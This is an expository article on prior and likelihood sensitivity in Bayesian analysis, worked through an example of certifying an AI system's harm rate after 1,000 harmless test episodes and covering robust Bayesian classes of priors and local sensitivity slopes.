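# Prior and likelihood sensitivity analysis in Bayesian models

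## What does it mean for a conclusion to depend on the prior or the likelihood?

Sensitivity analysis, in Bayesian statistics, is the practice of changing the assumptions of a probability model and recording how far its conclusions move. Bayesian statistics describes what someone knows about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution, and revises that distribution when data arrive. The revision needs two inputs. The prior is the distribution over the unknown quantity before anyone uses the data. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, for each value the unknown quantity might have. Bayes' rule multiplies them to give the posterior, the distribution after the data. With θ (theta) for the unknown quantity:

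posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ (a constant that makes the total probability 1)

People choose both the prior and the likelihood. Nobody observes a prior, and a likelihood rests on assumptions about how the data arose, such as the assumption that one test run does not affect the next. Robert and Rousseau (2010), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, consider checking the prior's influence a necessary part of every Bayesian analysis.

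A decision usually depends on one number from the posterior, the target quantity, such as the probability that a drug's complication rate is above some limit. The conclusion depends on the prior if another defensible prior would move that number past the threshold where the decision changes, and it depends on the likelihood if another defensible model of the data would do the same.

### Guarantees computed from a world model

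*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. These guarantees also depend on modelling assumptions. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that anyone can audit. This result holds only relative to the world model. If the model assigns too little probability to some route to harm, the guarantee will contain the same error even if the proof is flawless.

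Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also show how a guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 90% if ε = 0.0001 and 37% if ε = 0.001. Someone has to judge the value of ε without a proof, and the guarantee depends on that judgement. It depends on a prior more literally when the world model is a posterior over many candidate models and the bound on harm is calculated from all of them.

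### A thousand episodes without harm

A much smaller model shows the mechanism. Suppose a developer runs an AI system through 1,000 test episodes and sees no harm. Let θ be the harm rate, the probability that an episode ends in harm. The developer wants to claim with at least 95% posterior probability that θ is below 0.003, so the target quantity, P(θ > 0.003), must not exceed 0.05. Engineers have long run tests of this type, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which every run has the same probability of failure.

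If the episodes are also independent, the likelihood of 1,000 harmless ones is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 0.37 when θ is 0.001, 0.05 when θ is 0.003, and 0.00004 when θ is 0.01. The data are therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of one in a hundred, but hardly any evidence against one in a thousand.

The base prior is the uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls the resulting Bayesian estimate a common approach in safety applications. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant prior does not change its shape, so the posterior density is 1001 × (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.003 is 0.997¹⁰⁰¹ = 0.0494, so the claim passes by 0.0006.

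Other priors from the beta family are easy to try. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The updating rule, which *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* sets out, adds the number of harmful episodes to a and the number of harmless ones to b. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here.

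| Prior | P(θ < 0.003) before the test | Posterior | P(θ > 0.003) after the test | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 3.5% | Beta(0.5, 1000.5) | 0.014 | passes |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.3% | Beta(1, 1001) | 0.049 | just passes |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.0009% | Beta(2, 1001) | 0.198 | fails |

The last figure is 0.997¹⁰⁰¹ × (1 + 1001 × 0.003). By the updating rule, the uniform prior becomes Beta(2, 1) after one harmful episode. Adding one imagined harmful episode to the 1,000 real episodes without harm therefore quadruples the probability that the harm rate is over the limit.

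The uniform prior is not a neutral baseline for the other two. Robert and Rousseau explain that a prior that is flat in θ is not flat in the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and nothing in the problem favors one scale over the other. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is the Jeffreys prior for this problem, constructed so that the change of scale makes no difference. Beta(2, 1) is harder to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs, since its mean implies harm in two episodes out of three. But the uniform prior's mean implies harm in one episode out of two, which few developers believe either.

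The choice of likelihood can affect the conclusion more than the choice of prior. Suppose the 1,000 episodes are ten near-copies of each of 100 situations, and the system behaves identically in every copy. The test then provides only as much information as 100 independent episodes, and under the same uniform prior P(θ > 0.003) is 0.997¹⁰¹ = 0.74.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a driving example of the same form. They write that if an autonomous vehicle covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If each mile is treated as an independent trial, the uniform prior gives that claim a probability of 63%, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 84%, and Beta(2, 1) gives 26%, so whether the claim is probably true depends on the prior. They also caution that human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles once they are used to them.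 This is a problem for the likelihood, because the recorded miles would then no longer represent current traffic.

### When the data overwhelm the prior

A common reassurance is that the prior stops mattering with enough data. The log posterior is, up to a constant, a sum of one term from the prior and one from each observation. As observations accumulate, the prior's term stays the same size while the rest of the sum grows. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, for n independent observations from a well-behaved model and a prior density that is continuous and nowhere zero, the posterior approaches a normal curve that does not depend on the prior. As Robert and Rousseau state the result, the curve is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate (the value of θ under which the data are most probable), and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

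*Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests that the approximation becomes good at several hundred to several thousand observations, but whether 1,000 episodes are enough also depends on how many ended in harm. If 300 had, the posterior means under the three priors would be 0.3002, 0.3004 and 0.3011, and the choice of prior would hardly matter. With no harm at all, the means are 0.0005, 0.0010 and 0.0020, so the largest is four times the smallest. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) make the same comparison with 75 trials in *The prior can generally only be understood*. They say almost any prior will do after 40 successes, but the choice needs great care after 75 successes out of 75.

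The maximum likelihood estimate is now zero, at the edge of the possible range, where the normal approximation breaks down. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) points out that the standard theorem needs a prior density that is finite and above zero at the edge. The density of Beta(0.5, 0.5) is infinite at θ = 0, and that of Beta(2, 1) is zero.

A longer test brings the results under the three priors closer together only if the limit stays the same. For small harm rates, the target quantity depends almost entirely on the number of episodes multiplied by the limit, and that product is 3 here. A million harmless episodes with a limit of 0.000003 give 0.014, 0.050 and 0.199 under the three priors, so the results differ by practically the same amount as before.

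For the posterior mean to be accurate when events are rare, the expected number of events must be large, not just the number of observations. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016) prove this in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*. If the prior density behaves like a power of θ near zero, as every beta density does, there is a threshold N such that the posterior mean has a small relative error with high probability whenever the expected number of events, nθ, is at least N. They also show that no weaker condition on n and θ is enough. For the uniform prior they give N = 2/ε³, where ε is both the relative error and the permitted probability of exceeding it. With ε at 10%, N is 2,000 expected harms, or two million episodes at a harm rate of 0.001. This bound is higher than necessary, since a normal approximation suggests that about 270 expected harms would be enough, but no harms were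 observed in the running example.

A prior can also be far stronger than it looks. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, consider an analyst who expects a rate of about 0.001 and picks a beta prior with that mean, Beta(0.01, 9.99). With 100 observations and a true rate of 0.001, the 95% intervals from this analysis contain the true rate only about 10% of the time, because the prior puts most of its weight on rates far closer to zero. In the running example, this prior gives the claim θ < 0.003 a probability of 97% before the developer runs any episodes.

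A likelihood is weak if it carries little information about a quantity compared with the prior, which can happen even in large samples. Gelman and colleagues reanalyse a survey of about 3,000 people from which a published paper had concluded that attractive parents have more daughters. The estimated difference was 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that the effect is positive. But the proportion of girls at birth hardly varies between human populations, and a prior that reflects this (normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points) lowers the probability to about 53%.

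Robert and Rousseau note that the theorem also often fails when the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. In a well-known case they describe, one instrument measures each of n objects twice, and the model estimates the instrument's error variance along with the n true values. As n grows, the estimated variance converges to half the true variance under Jeffreys' prior, but to the true variance under a prior that is flat in the true values and proportional to one over the standard deviation.

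Finally, the data provide no information about some quantities. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses economic models in which many parameter values fit the data equally well. The likelihood is flat across those values, so the data never change how the prior divides probability among them, and a policy based on that division depends on the prior even with unlimited data. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of such models.

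The same thing can happen in safety testing. Suppose that the tests leave out 1% of the situations in deployment, and that the harm rate is ψ in those situations and θ in the rest. The overall harm rate is then 0.99θ + 0.01ψ. Under a uniform prior on ψ, independent of θ, the probability that ψ > 0.3 is 0.7, so the probability that the overall rate exceeds 0.003 is at least 0.7. A million more harmless episodes from the tested situations would not change the probability that ψ > 0.3.

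### Sensitive is not the same as wrong

If the true harm rate is 0.0001, the developer's claim is correct, whatever the table shows for Beta(2, 1). Sensitivity means that the decision depends partly on the prior as well as the test results, and the prior may be a good one. Depaoli, Winter and Visser (2020), in *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics*, insist that a result that changes with the prior is not a bad result, but needs more careful reporting.

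The opposite case is more worrying for safety. After 10,000 harmless episodes, the probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.003 is less than one in a billion under all three priors. If the test environment lacks the situations in which the system does harm, that agreement is no evidence of safety, because all three calculations use the same wrong likelihood. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* that even if their diagnostic finds no sensitivity, the model may still react to kinds of changes that the diagnostic does not make.

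### By hand, over a class, or by derivative

The table above is a sensitivity analysis done by hand. In the procedure Depaoli and colleagues describe, the analyst fits the model with the original prior, refits it with some alternatives, compares the results, and reports everything without switching to a prior that gives a nicer answer. Such an analysis is easy to follow, but it covers only the alternatives the analyst thought of, and each refit of a large model can take a long time. Depaoli and colleagues cite a review of 25 years of Bayesian work in psychology, in which only 16.2% of the applied studies reported a sensitivity analysis.

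Global sensitivity analysis considers a whole class of priors compatible with what is known, rather than a handful of alternatives, and finds the lowest and highest values of the target quantity over that class. The class might be a parametric family, or every mixture of the base prior with a small weight epsilon on some other prior. For example, if the class is Beta(a, 1) with a between 0.5 and 2, the probability that θ exceeds 0.003 ranges from 0.014 to 0.198. Because this range includes 0.05, whether the claim holds depends on which prior in the class is used. A sceptic would want to know this range, but *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) describes such extremes as difficult or impossible to compute outside special cases. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models* (2013) calls the global approach desirable but impractical for models in which the priors'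 parameters have their own priors.

Local sensitivity is the derivative of the target quantity with respect to a small change in the prior or the likelihood. At a = 1 the derivative with respect to a is about 0.096. The claim holds by a margin of only 0.0006, so it fails once a passes roughly 1.006, a change in the prior too small for anyone to justify or rule out. The derivative shows this without a search over a class of priors, but it is less reliable further from the base prior. Linear extrapolation predicts 0.145 at a = 2, where the exact value is 0.198, and 0.0015 at a = 0.5, where the exact value is 0.014. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) describes local methods as clearly inadequate for many complex models, where the posterior can respond very nonlinearly to changes in the assumptions.

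## How far can a conclusion move over a whole class of priors?

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from the claim that nobody can state a prior exactly. A developer may be sure that a harm rate of 0.001 is more plausible than one of 0.01, but they cannot work out whether it is seven or eight times as plausible. Robust Bayesians therefore use global sensitivity analysis, which finds the range of conclusions produced by the class of all priors that fit what the developer knows. Mathematicians call the ends of this range the infimum and the supremum, because priors in the class may bring the conclusion arbitrarily close to an end without reaching it.

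Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, traces the idea to I. J. Good and credits James Berger with reviving it in 1984. Berger stated in 1986 that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data would give approximately the same one, as Lavine (1987) quotes in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994) accordingly covers classes of likelihoods as well as classes of priors. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, thinks imprecision in the model of the data typically matters more than imprecision in the prior, but that model selection and hypothesis tests deal better with imprecision in the model.

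Checking a whole class of priors can lead to a different conclusion than trying many priors by hand. In *Applying Non-parametric Robust Bayesian Analysis to Non-Opinionated Judicial Neutrality*, Kadane, Moreno and colleagues describe two analyses of a trial of ECMO, which oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. Kass and Greenhouse tried 84 priors and reported that the decision to stop the trial was reasonably robust. Greenhouse and Wasserman later allowed small departures of any kind from one base prior and found the same decision more equivocal.

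### What makes a class of priors useful

According to Berger's criteria, as Pericchi lists them, a class of priors should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extensible to models with many parameters. These criteria conflict. A class with one member gives an ordinary Bayesian analysis. The class of all priors is useless in the running example, because a prior with all its weight on a harm rate of 0.004 makes P(θ > 0.003) equal to 1 after any test, and a prior with all its weight on zero makes that probability 0. Kadane and colleagues call such bounds trivial because they are the same whatever the data.

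Parametric classes are the easiest to handle. Finding the range for Beta(a, 1) required checking only the two end points, a = 0.5 and a = 2. But parametric classes may be too narrow. The density of a Beta(a, 1) prior rises steadily from 0 to 1, falls steadily or stays flat, so no prior in the class can peak near a harm rate of 0.004. Nonparametric classes can include such priors because they restrict something other than the formula for the density.

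### Contamination, and why the extremes lie at single points

An epsilon-contamination class consists of mixtures of the base prior π₀ with some other distribution q:

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

The number ε is the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst considers possible. Huber studied the class in 1973 with no restriction on q. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) added versions that require either q to be symmetric with a single peak or the whole mixture to have a single peak.

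A search over every possible q sounds hopeless, but it reduces to a search over single values of θ. Write L(θ) for the likelihood, and let g(θ) be 1 when θ exceeds 0.003 and 0 otherwise. The target quantity is then a ratio:

P(θ > 0.003 | data) = ∫ g(θ) L(θ) π(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ

Both integrals are linear in the prior, which means that mixing two priors mixes the integrals in the same proportions. The ratio itself is not linear, but multiplying out removes the difficulty. The ratio is at most s exactly when

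∫ [g(θ) − s] L(θ) π(θ) dθ ≤ 0

The contamination adds ε times the average of [g(θ) − s] L(θ) under q to the left side. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the q that raises the target quantity most puts all its weight on the θ where [g(θ) − s] L(θ) is largest. The same argument with the smallest value in place of the largest gives the lowest value of the target quantity. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes this geometrically for quantities with finitely many values, where every member of the class is a mixture of priors that are each contaminated at one point.

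In the running example the bracket is negative below the limit and positive above it, where the likelihood falls as θ grows. The worst place for the contamination is therefore just above 0.003. The likelihood there is 0.0496, the average likelihood under the uniform prior is 1/1001, and with ε at 1% the target quantity becomes

(0.99 × 0.0494/1001 + 0.01 × 0.0496) ÷ (0.99/1001 + 0.01 × 0.0496) = 0.367

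The most favourable contamination puts all its mass at θ = 0, where the likelihood is 1, and lowers the posterior probability to 0.0044. With a 1% doubt about the base prior, the posterior probability can therefore be anywhere from 0.0044 to 0.367, compared with 0.049 under the base prior alone.

*Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) gives a formula that explains why such a small change to the prior has such a large effect. The posterior expectation under a contaminated prior is a weighted mean of the posterior expectations under π₀ and q, with weights that depend on the data. The probability of 1,000 harmless episodes is about 5% under q, which puts the harm rate just above 0.003, but about 0.1% under the uniform prior π₀, which puts most of its weight on harm rates that make such a result extremely unlikely. The data are therefore about 50 times as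 probable under q as under π₀, so the weight on q grows from 1% before the test to 33% after it.

The test also widens the range. Before it, the priors in the class nearly agree, with P(θ > 0.003) between 0.987 and 0.997 for all of them. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) calls it dilation when the posterior range is wider than the prior range. More testing eventually reverses the dilation here. After about 2,000 harmless episodes, the highest value of P(θ > 0.003) over the 1% class falls below 0.05. With only 1,000, the claim holds under arbitrary contamination only if ε is less than about one in 80,000.

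### Limits on the ratio of densities

A point mass is an extreme object, and a density-ratio class has no room for one when its bounds are finite. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, introduced the class. An analyst chooses a lower function l(θ) and an upper function u(θ), draws any curve between them, and rescales the curve so that its total probability is 1. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, give the resulting bounds. For an event E, the highest probability is

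∫ u over E ÷ (∫ u over E + ∫ l outside E)

The lowest probability has l and u the other way round. To get posterior bounds, one multiplies both functions by the likelihood first.

Take the uniform density for l and twice the uniform density for u. For any prior in this class, the density at one harm rate is at most twice the density at another. The highest posterior probability of exceeding the limit is (2 × 0.0494) ÷ (2 × 0.0494 + 0.9506) = 0.094, and the lowest is 0.025. In terms of odds, the base posterior odds are 0.052, and a class with factor 2 can at most double or halve them. The claim still fails, because it holds only for factors up to 1.012. About 220 further harmless episodes would be enough to restore it for a factor of 2.

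Updating a density-ratio class multiplies both of its bounds by the likelihood, so the result is another density-ratio class. Wang and colleagues report a proof by Wasserman that no other kind of class keeps its form both under updating and when the analyst averages out some of the parameters. In the running example, the factor therefore stays at 2 however long the test runs. Two people at opposite ends of the class always disagree by a factor of four about the odds that the harm rate exceeds the limit, because one doubles the base odds and the other halves them. The disagreement matters less in practice as data accumulate. DeRobertis and Hartigan show that in large samples the range of a posterior expectation extends about a fixed number of posterior standard deviations to either side, and those standard deviations shrink with more data.

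Pericchi says the bounds can be very hard to choose. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure for a single parameter. An expert gives an interval instead of a single value for each of several quantiles, the analyst fixes plausible shapes for l and u, and a computer finds the smallest class consistent with the intervals. When no expert is available, they consider it reasonable to put bounds around an existing prior, as the factor of 2 does here.

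### Quantiles alone are too weak

People often find it easier to state the probability of a range than to draw a density. A quantile class contains every prior that gives certain intervals the stated probabilities. Pericchi calls this class natural for elicitation, but warns that it includes very wild priors.

In the running example, suppose the developer keeps only the uniform prior's 0.3% probability for rates below 0.003, and the class contains every prior that satisfies this constraint. One such prior puts the 0.3% just below the limit and the other 99.7% just above it. The likelihood is practically the same at both places, so the posterior probability of exceeding the limit stays at 0.997. Another prior puts the 99.7% at θ = 1, which a single harmless episode rules out, so its posterior probability of exceeding the limit is zero. Every prior in the class gives this probability as 0.997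 before the test, but the posterior values cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Analysts of tested software nevertheless use constraints of this kind to construct worst-case priors, but they choose the constraints more carefully.

### Relative entropy and large models

With several parameters the extremes are harder to find, and Kadane and colleagues note that they also tend to be far apart. *Global Robust Bayesian Analysis in Large Models* (Ho, 2020) develops a method for economic models with dozens of parameters. Its class contains every prior within a given relative entropy of the base prior. Relative entropy is the average, under the alternative prior, of the logarithm of that prior's density divided by the base prior's density. It is zero when the two priors are the same, and it does not depend on the scale used to measure θ.

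Ho turns the question round. The analyst names a posterior value s for the target quantity, and the method finds the prior closest to the base prior that produces it. This worst-case prior always has the form

base prior × exp{λ L(θ) [g(θ) − s]} ÷ (a constant)

The analyst has to solve for only one unknown, the number λ, however many parameters the model has, and then reweights the existing simulated draws from the original prior and posterior. If the likelihood has a sharp peak, a few draws receive nearly all the weight and the answer becomes unreliable, so Ho moves to the worst case through a sequence of intermediate distributions. With approximations to the likelihood, the whole calculation takes about as long as estimating the model once.

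In the running example, we can set s to 0.094, the upper bound under the density-ratio class. The closest prior that reaches it cuts the density to about 0.4 times the base value at θ = 0 and raises it to about 1.6 times the base value just above 0.003. At larger values of θ, where the likelihood is close to zero, it barely changes the density. The relative entropy is only about 0.00021. Ho warns against taking such a figure at face value, because when the likelihood is concentrated in a small region, changing the prior there adds little relative entropy. The uniform prior has only 0.3% of its probability below 0.003, so even a drastic redistribution in that region has little effect on the total. He therefore rescales relative entropy by comparison with a normal model that has similar prior and posterior variances.

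In one of Ho's examples, two models have the same prior, posterior mean (0.942) and posterior standard deviation (0.485), but differ in how sensitive they are to the prior. The likelihood has a single peak in the first model, while the second adds another peak at −1 that the prior suppresses. Over the same relative-entropy class of priors, the lowest posterior mean is 0.224 in the first model and 0.002 in the second. The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to the prior mean does not reveal this difference. In a much-studied model of how output responds to monetary policy, Ho finds that the upper end of the error band is very sensitive to the prior and the lower end is not, and that the prior on wage rigidity is particularly important.

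Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, also build a class of priors around a benchmark prior, for models in which the data leave some quantities undetermined. They then choose the decision with the best worst-case result over that class.

### Excluding priors that nobody holds

An obvious objection to the figure of 0.367 is that no one believes the prior behind it. A developer would need a specific reason to put 1% of the probability on a harm rate of 0.0030001. If the upper bound comes from a prior that no one would hold, it is little help in judging whether reasonable people would disagree. Robust Bayesians accept this objection, so they restrict the shape of the prior.

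Requiring every prior to have a single peak is a natural restriction, but it achieves nothing here unless the analyst also says where the peak is, because a uniform density with a narrow spike just above 0.003 still qualifies. Sivaganesan's class requires every prior to have its peak where the base prior does, but the base prior here is uniform and has no peak. The developer therefore has to supply the location, and the answer depends on which location is chosen.

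Suppose the developer judges that the density never rises as the harm rate increases, which puts the peak at zero. Any such prior is a mixture of uniform distributions, each running from 0 to some value c. (Kadane and colleagues use the symmetric version of this fact, a theorem of Khinchine, in which the uniform distributions are centred on the peak.) For a uniform distribution from 0 to c, with c above the limit, the posterior probability of exceeding 0.003 is

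(0.997¹⁰⁰¹ − (1 − c)¹⁰⁰¹) ÷ (1 − (1 − c)¹⁰⁰¹)

This is never more than 0.997¹⁰⁰¹ = 0.0494, the value for c = 1. The posterior probability under a mixture is a weighted average of such values, so it cannot exceed 0.0494 either. The claim therefore holds for every prior in this class, whatever the value of ε. Anyone who accepts the likelihood and agrees that the prior density should not increase with the harm rate has to accept the claim.

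But someone who has seen similar systems cause harm about once in 1,000 episodes would put the peak at 0.001. With 1% contamination and the peak fixed there, the upper bound is 0.083. The worst contamination spreads its weight evenly from 0.001 to about 0.0056. This has the form that Sivaganesan proves for the highest probability of an interval, where the worst prior equals (1 − ε)π₀ except over one stretch where it is constant. Fixing the peak removes most of the increase from 0.049 to 0.367, but the bound is still too high for the claim to pass.

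| Class of priors | Lowest P(θ > 0.003) | Highest P(θ > 0.003) | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(a, 1), a from 0.5 to 2 | 0.014 | 0.198 | fails for some priors |
| 1% contamination, arbitrary | 0.0044 | 0.367 | fails for some priors |
| 1% contamination, single peak at 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.083 | fails for some priors |
| 1% contamination, density never rises | 0.0044 | 0.049 | holds for all |
| Density ratio, factor 2 | 0.025 | 0.094 | fails for some priors |
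| Probability below 0.003 fixed at 0.3% | 0 | 0.997 | fails for some priors |
| Relative entropy up to 0.00021 | 0.026 | 0.094 | fails for some priors |

Constraining the shape of the priors can also keep an analysis from understating how secure a conclusion is. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out ranges for posterior means, variances and probabilities when the contamination has a single peak. Sivaganesan's later paper includes an example with a normal prior (mean 0, variance 2), one measurement with variance 1, and 10% contamination that preserves the prior's peak. If the measurement is 1, an interval with 95% posterior probability under the normal prior has a probability between 94.5% and 95.1% over the class. If the measurement is 3, the range is 86.1% to 96.3%. The class is the same in both cases, but the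 second range is much wider because a measurement of 3 is farther from what the prior predicts, which is known as prior-data conflict.

Restricting the class to priors with a plausible shape sometimes doesn't narrow the conclusions enough. Kadane and colleagues analyse a lawsuit over whether a company fired older employees at an unusually high rate. The unknown is the log-odds ratio, which is zero if the policy was neutral and positive if it disadvantaged employees over 40. A neutral judge's prior should presumably be symmetric about zero and peak there. This class includes mixtures of a narrow spike around zero and an extremely wide uniform distribution. Under the wide part, nearly everyone fired would come from one age group, so any data in which both groups were fired rule it out. The spike divides its probability equally between slight discrimination against older employees and slight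 favouring of them, so the posterior probability of discrimination is one half for all such data.

To fix this, they asked what a neutral judge would expect to observe. They kept only priors that gave every possible outcome of a round of firings some minimum probability, which excluded both the extreme spike and the extreme uniform distribution. Varying this minimum by a factor of 10 or 100 hardly affected the bounds, and the earlier conclusions held up. The exercise also showed that the prior's behaviour very near zero and very far from it needed attention.

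Kadane and colleagues draw on Berger's point that a conclusion may appear fragile only because of priors that the data discredit. This defence does not help the developer in the running example. The data support a harm rate just above 0.003 much better than they support the uniform prior as a whole, so a rule that discards priors with poor predictions would discard the uniform prior first. The case against the spike has to come from knowledge about the system, such as a reason to think that the density does not rise near the limit.

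### Sets of priors as a description of belief

So far, each member of the class has been a candidate for the one prior the developer would state with perfect introspection. In Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, the set itself describes belief. The lowest and highest probabilities over the set, which he calls lower and upper probabilities, then matter more than any prior inside it. Pericchi describes this as the contrast between a class of reasonable priors and a reasonable class of priors. He explains that coherent behaviour does not require arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities. DeRobertis and Hartigan likewise interpret their interval of measures as a willingness to accept a certain family of bets.

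The two interpretations share most of their calculations but lead to different classes. A robust Bayesian uses a class of priors close to a sensible one. Someone who wants to represent ignorance looks for a class that restricts the conclusion as little as possible before the data and still gives useful answers afterwards. Pericchi calls these near-ignorance classes, and an example for the harm rate is the set of all beta priors with a + b equal to a fixed number. Before the test, P(θ > 0.003) can be anything between 0 and 1 over this set. After 1,000 harmless episodes, it lies between 0 and 0.0496 if a + b = 1, so the claim passes with no initial opinion about the limit. If a + b = 2, the range is 0 to 0.198 and the claim fails. The sum a + b works like a number of imagined episodes, all of which ended in harm in the worst case. Near-ignorance removes the need to say where the harm rate probably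 lies, but someone still has to choose a + b, and Pericchi concedes that the classes proposed so far "still require some prior elicitation and are not fully automatic".

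## How fast does a conclusion move when the prior changes slightly?

When the range of the target quantity over a class of priors is too hard to compute, an analyst can compute local sensitivity instead, which is the rate at which the quantity changes as the prior moves away from the base prior. They can usually get this rate from the base posterior without refitting the model.

### The slope is a covariance

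Suppose the prior πₐ(θ) depends on a hyperparameter, a number that sets its shape, such as the a in Beta(a, 1). With L(θ) for the likelihood, the posterior expectation of any function g(θ) is

Eₐ[g] = ∫ g(θ) L(θ) πₐ(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ L(θ) πₐ(θ) dθ

The derivative of πₐ with respect to a is πₐ times the derivative of log πₐ. Call this last derivative h(θ). Differentiating either integral therefore just inserts a factor of h(θ), and the quotient rule gives

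dEₐ[g]/da = E[g h] − E[g] E[h] = Cov(g, h)

with every expectation taken under the base posterior. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* contains a full proof, whose main condition is that one may differentiate inside the integrals. Adding a constant to h does not change the covariance, so the analyst can ignore the prior's normalizing constant. The identity also covers a hyperparameter of the likelihood, if h is the derivative of the log likelihood instead.

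In the running example, g is 1 when θ exceeds 0.003 and 0 otherwise. The log density of Beta(a, 1) is log a + (a − 1) log θ, so h is log θ plus a constant. Because g takes only the values 0 and 1, its covariance with h is the probability that g = 1 times the difference between the average of h when g = 1 and its overall average. The posterior average of log θ is −5.55 when g = 1 and −7.49 overall, so the slope at a = 1 is 0.0494 × 1.94 = 0.096.

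The same calculation for Beta(1, b) uses log(1 − θ) in place of log θ and gives a slope of −0.00015, about 650 times smaller. Under the updating rule, a counts imagined harmful episodes and b counts imagined harmless ones. Adding one imagined harmless episode to 1,000 real ones hardly matters, but there are no real harmful episodes, so adding an imagined one has a much larger effect. An analyst with time to justify only one of the two numbers should choose a.

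Most models have no such formulas, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to simulate thousands of draws from the posterior. They can then estimate the slope as the sample covariance of g and h over those draws, without running MCMC again. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) also computes local diagnostics from MCMC and proposes one for prior-data conflict.

With S independent draws, the standard error of the estimated slope is approximately the standard deviation of (g − E[g])(h − E[h]) divided by √S. In the running example that standard deviation is 0.41, so 4,000 draws give a slope of 0.096 with a standard error of 0.006. Nearly all of this error comes from the about 200 draws above the limit. The slope is accurate enough to be useful, but the same draws estimate the target quantity with a standard error of 0.0034, nearly six times the margin of 0.0006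 by which the claim passes.

MCMC draws are not independent, so S should be the effective number of draws, which can be far smaller than the actual number. In an online advertising model from *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, 5,000 draws were equivalent to only 28 and 33 independent draws for the means of two of the parameters.

### Mixing in a second prior

An epsilon-contamination of π₀ with q also has a slope at ε = 0, because the weight on q in the posterior expectation changes with ε. Let R be the marginal likelihood under q (the likelihood averaged over q) divided by the marginal likelihood under π₀. The posterior weight on q is then

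w = εR ÷ (1 + ε(R − 1))

For very small ε this is εR, so the slope is

R × (E_q[g] − E₀[g])

where E_q and E₀ are the posterior expectations under q and π₀. A prior q is therefore influential only if it leads to a different conclusion and also predicts the data reasonably well. Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, credits this form to several statisticians, including Sivaganesan. He also writes it as a posterior covariance, with h(θ) = q(θ)/π₀(θ). Posterior draws can therefore estimate the slope without either marginal likelihood, as long as q has a density and is not so narrow that only a few draws fall where it is large.

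If q puts all its weight on a single point θ, the slope becomes a function of that point, the influence function:

I(θ) = L(θ) × (g(θ) − E₀[g]) ÷ ∫ L(t) π₀(t) dt

The slope for any other q is the average of the influence function I under q, so no contamination raises the target quantity faster than a point mass where I is highest. The table gives I for the running example and compares the linear prediction with the exact result for a contamination weight of 1%.

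| Contaminating harm rate | R | Slope | Linear prediction at ε = 0.01 | Exact P(θ > 0.003) at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1001 | −49.5 | −0.445 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 368 | −18.2 | −0.132 | 0.010 |
| just below 0.003 | 49.6 | −2.5 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| just above 0.003 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 0.521 | 0.367 |
| 0.005 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

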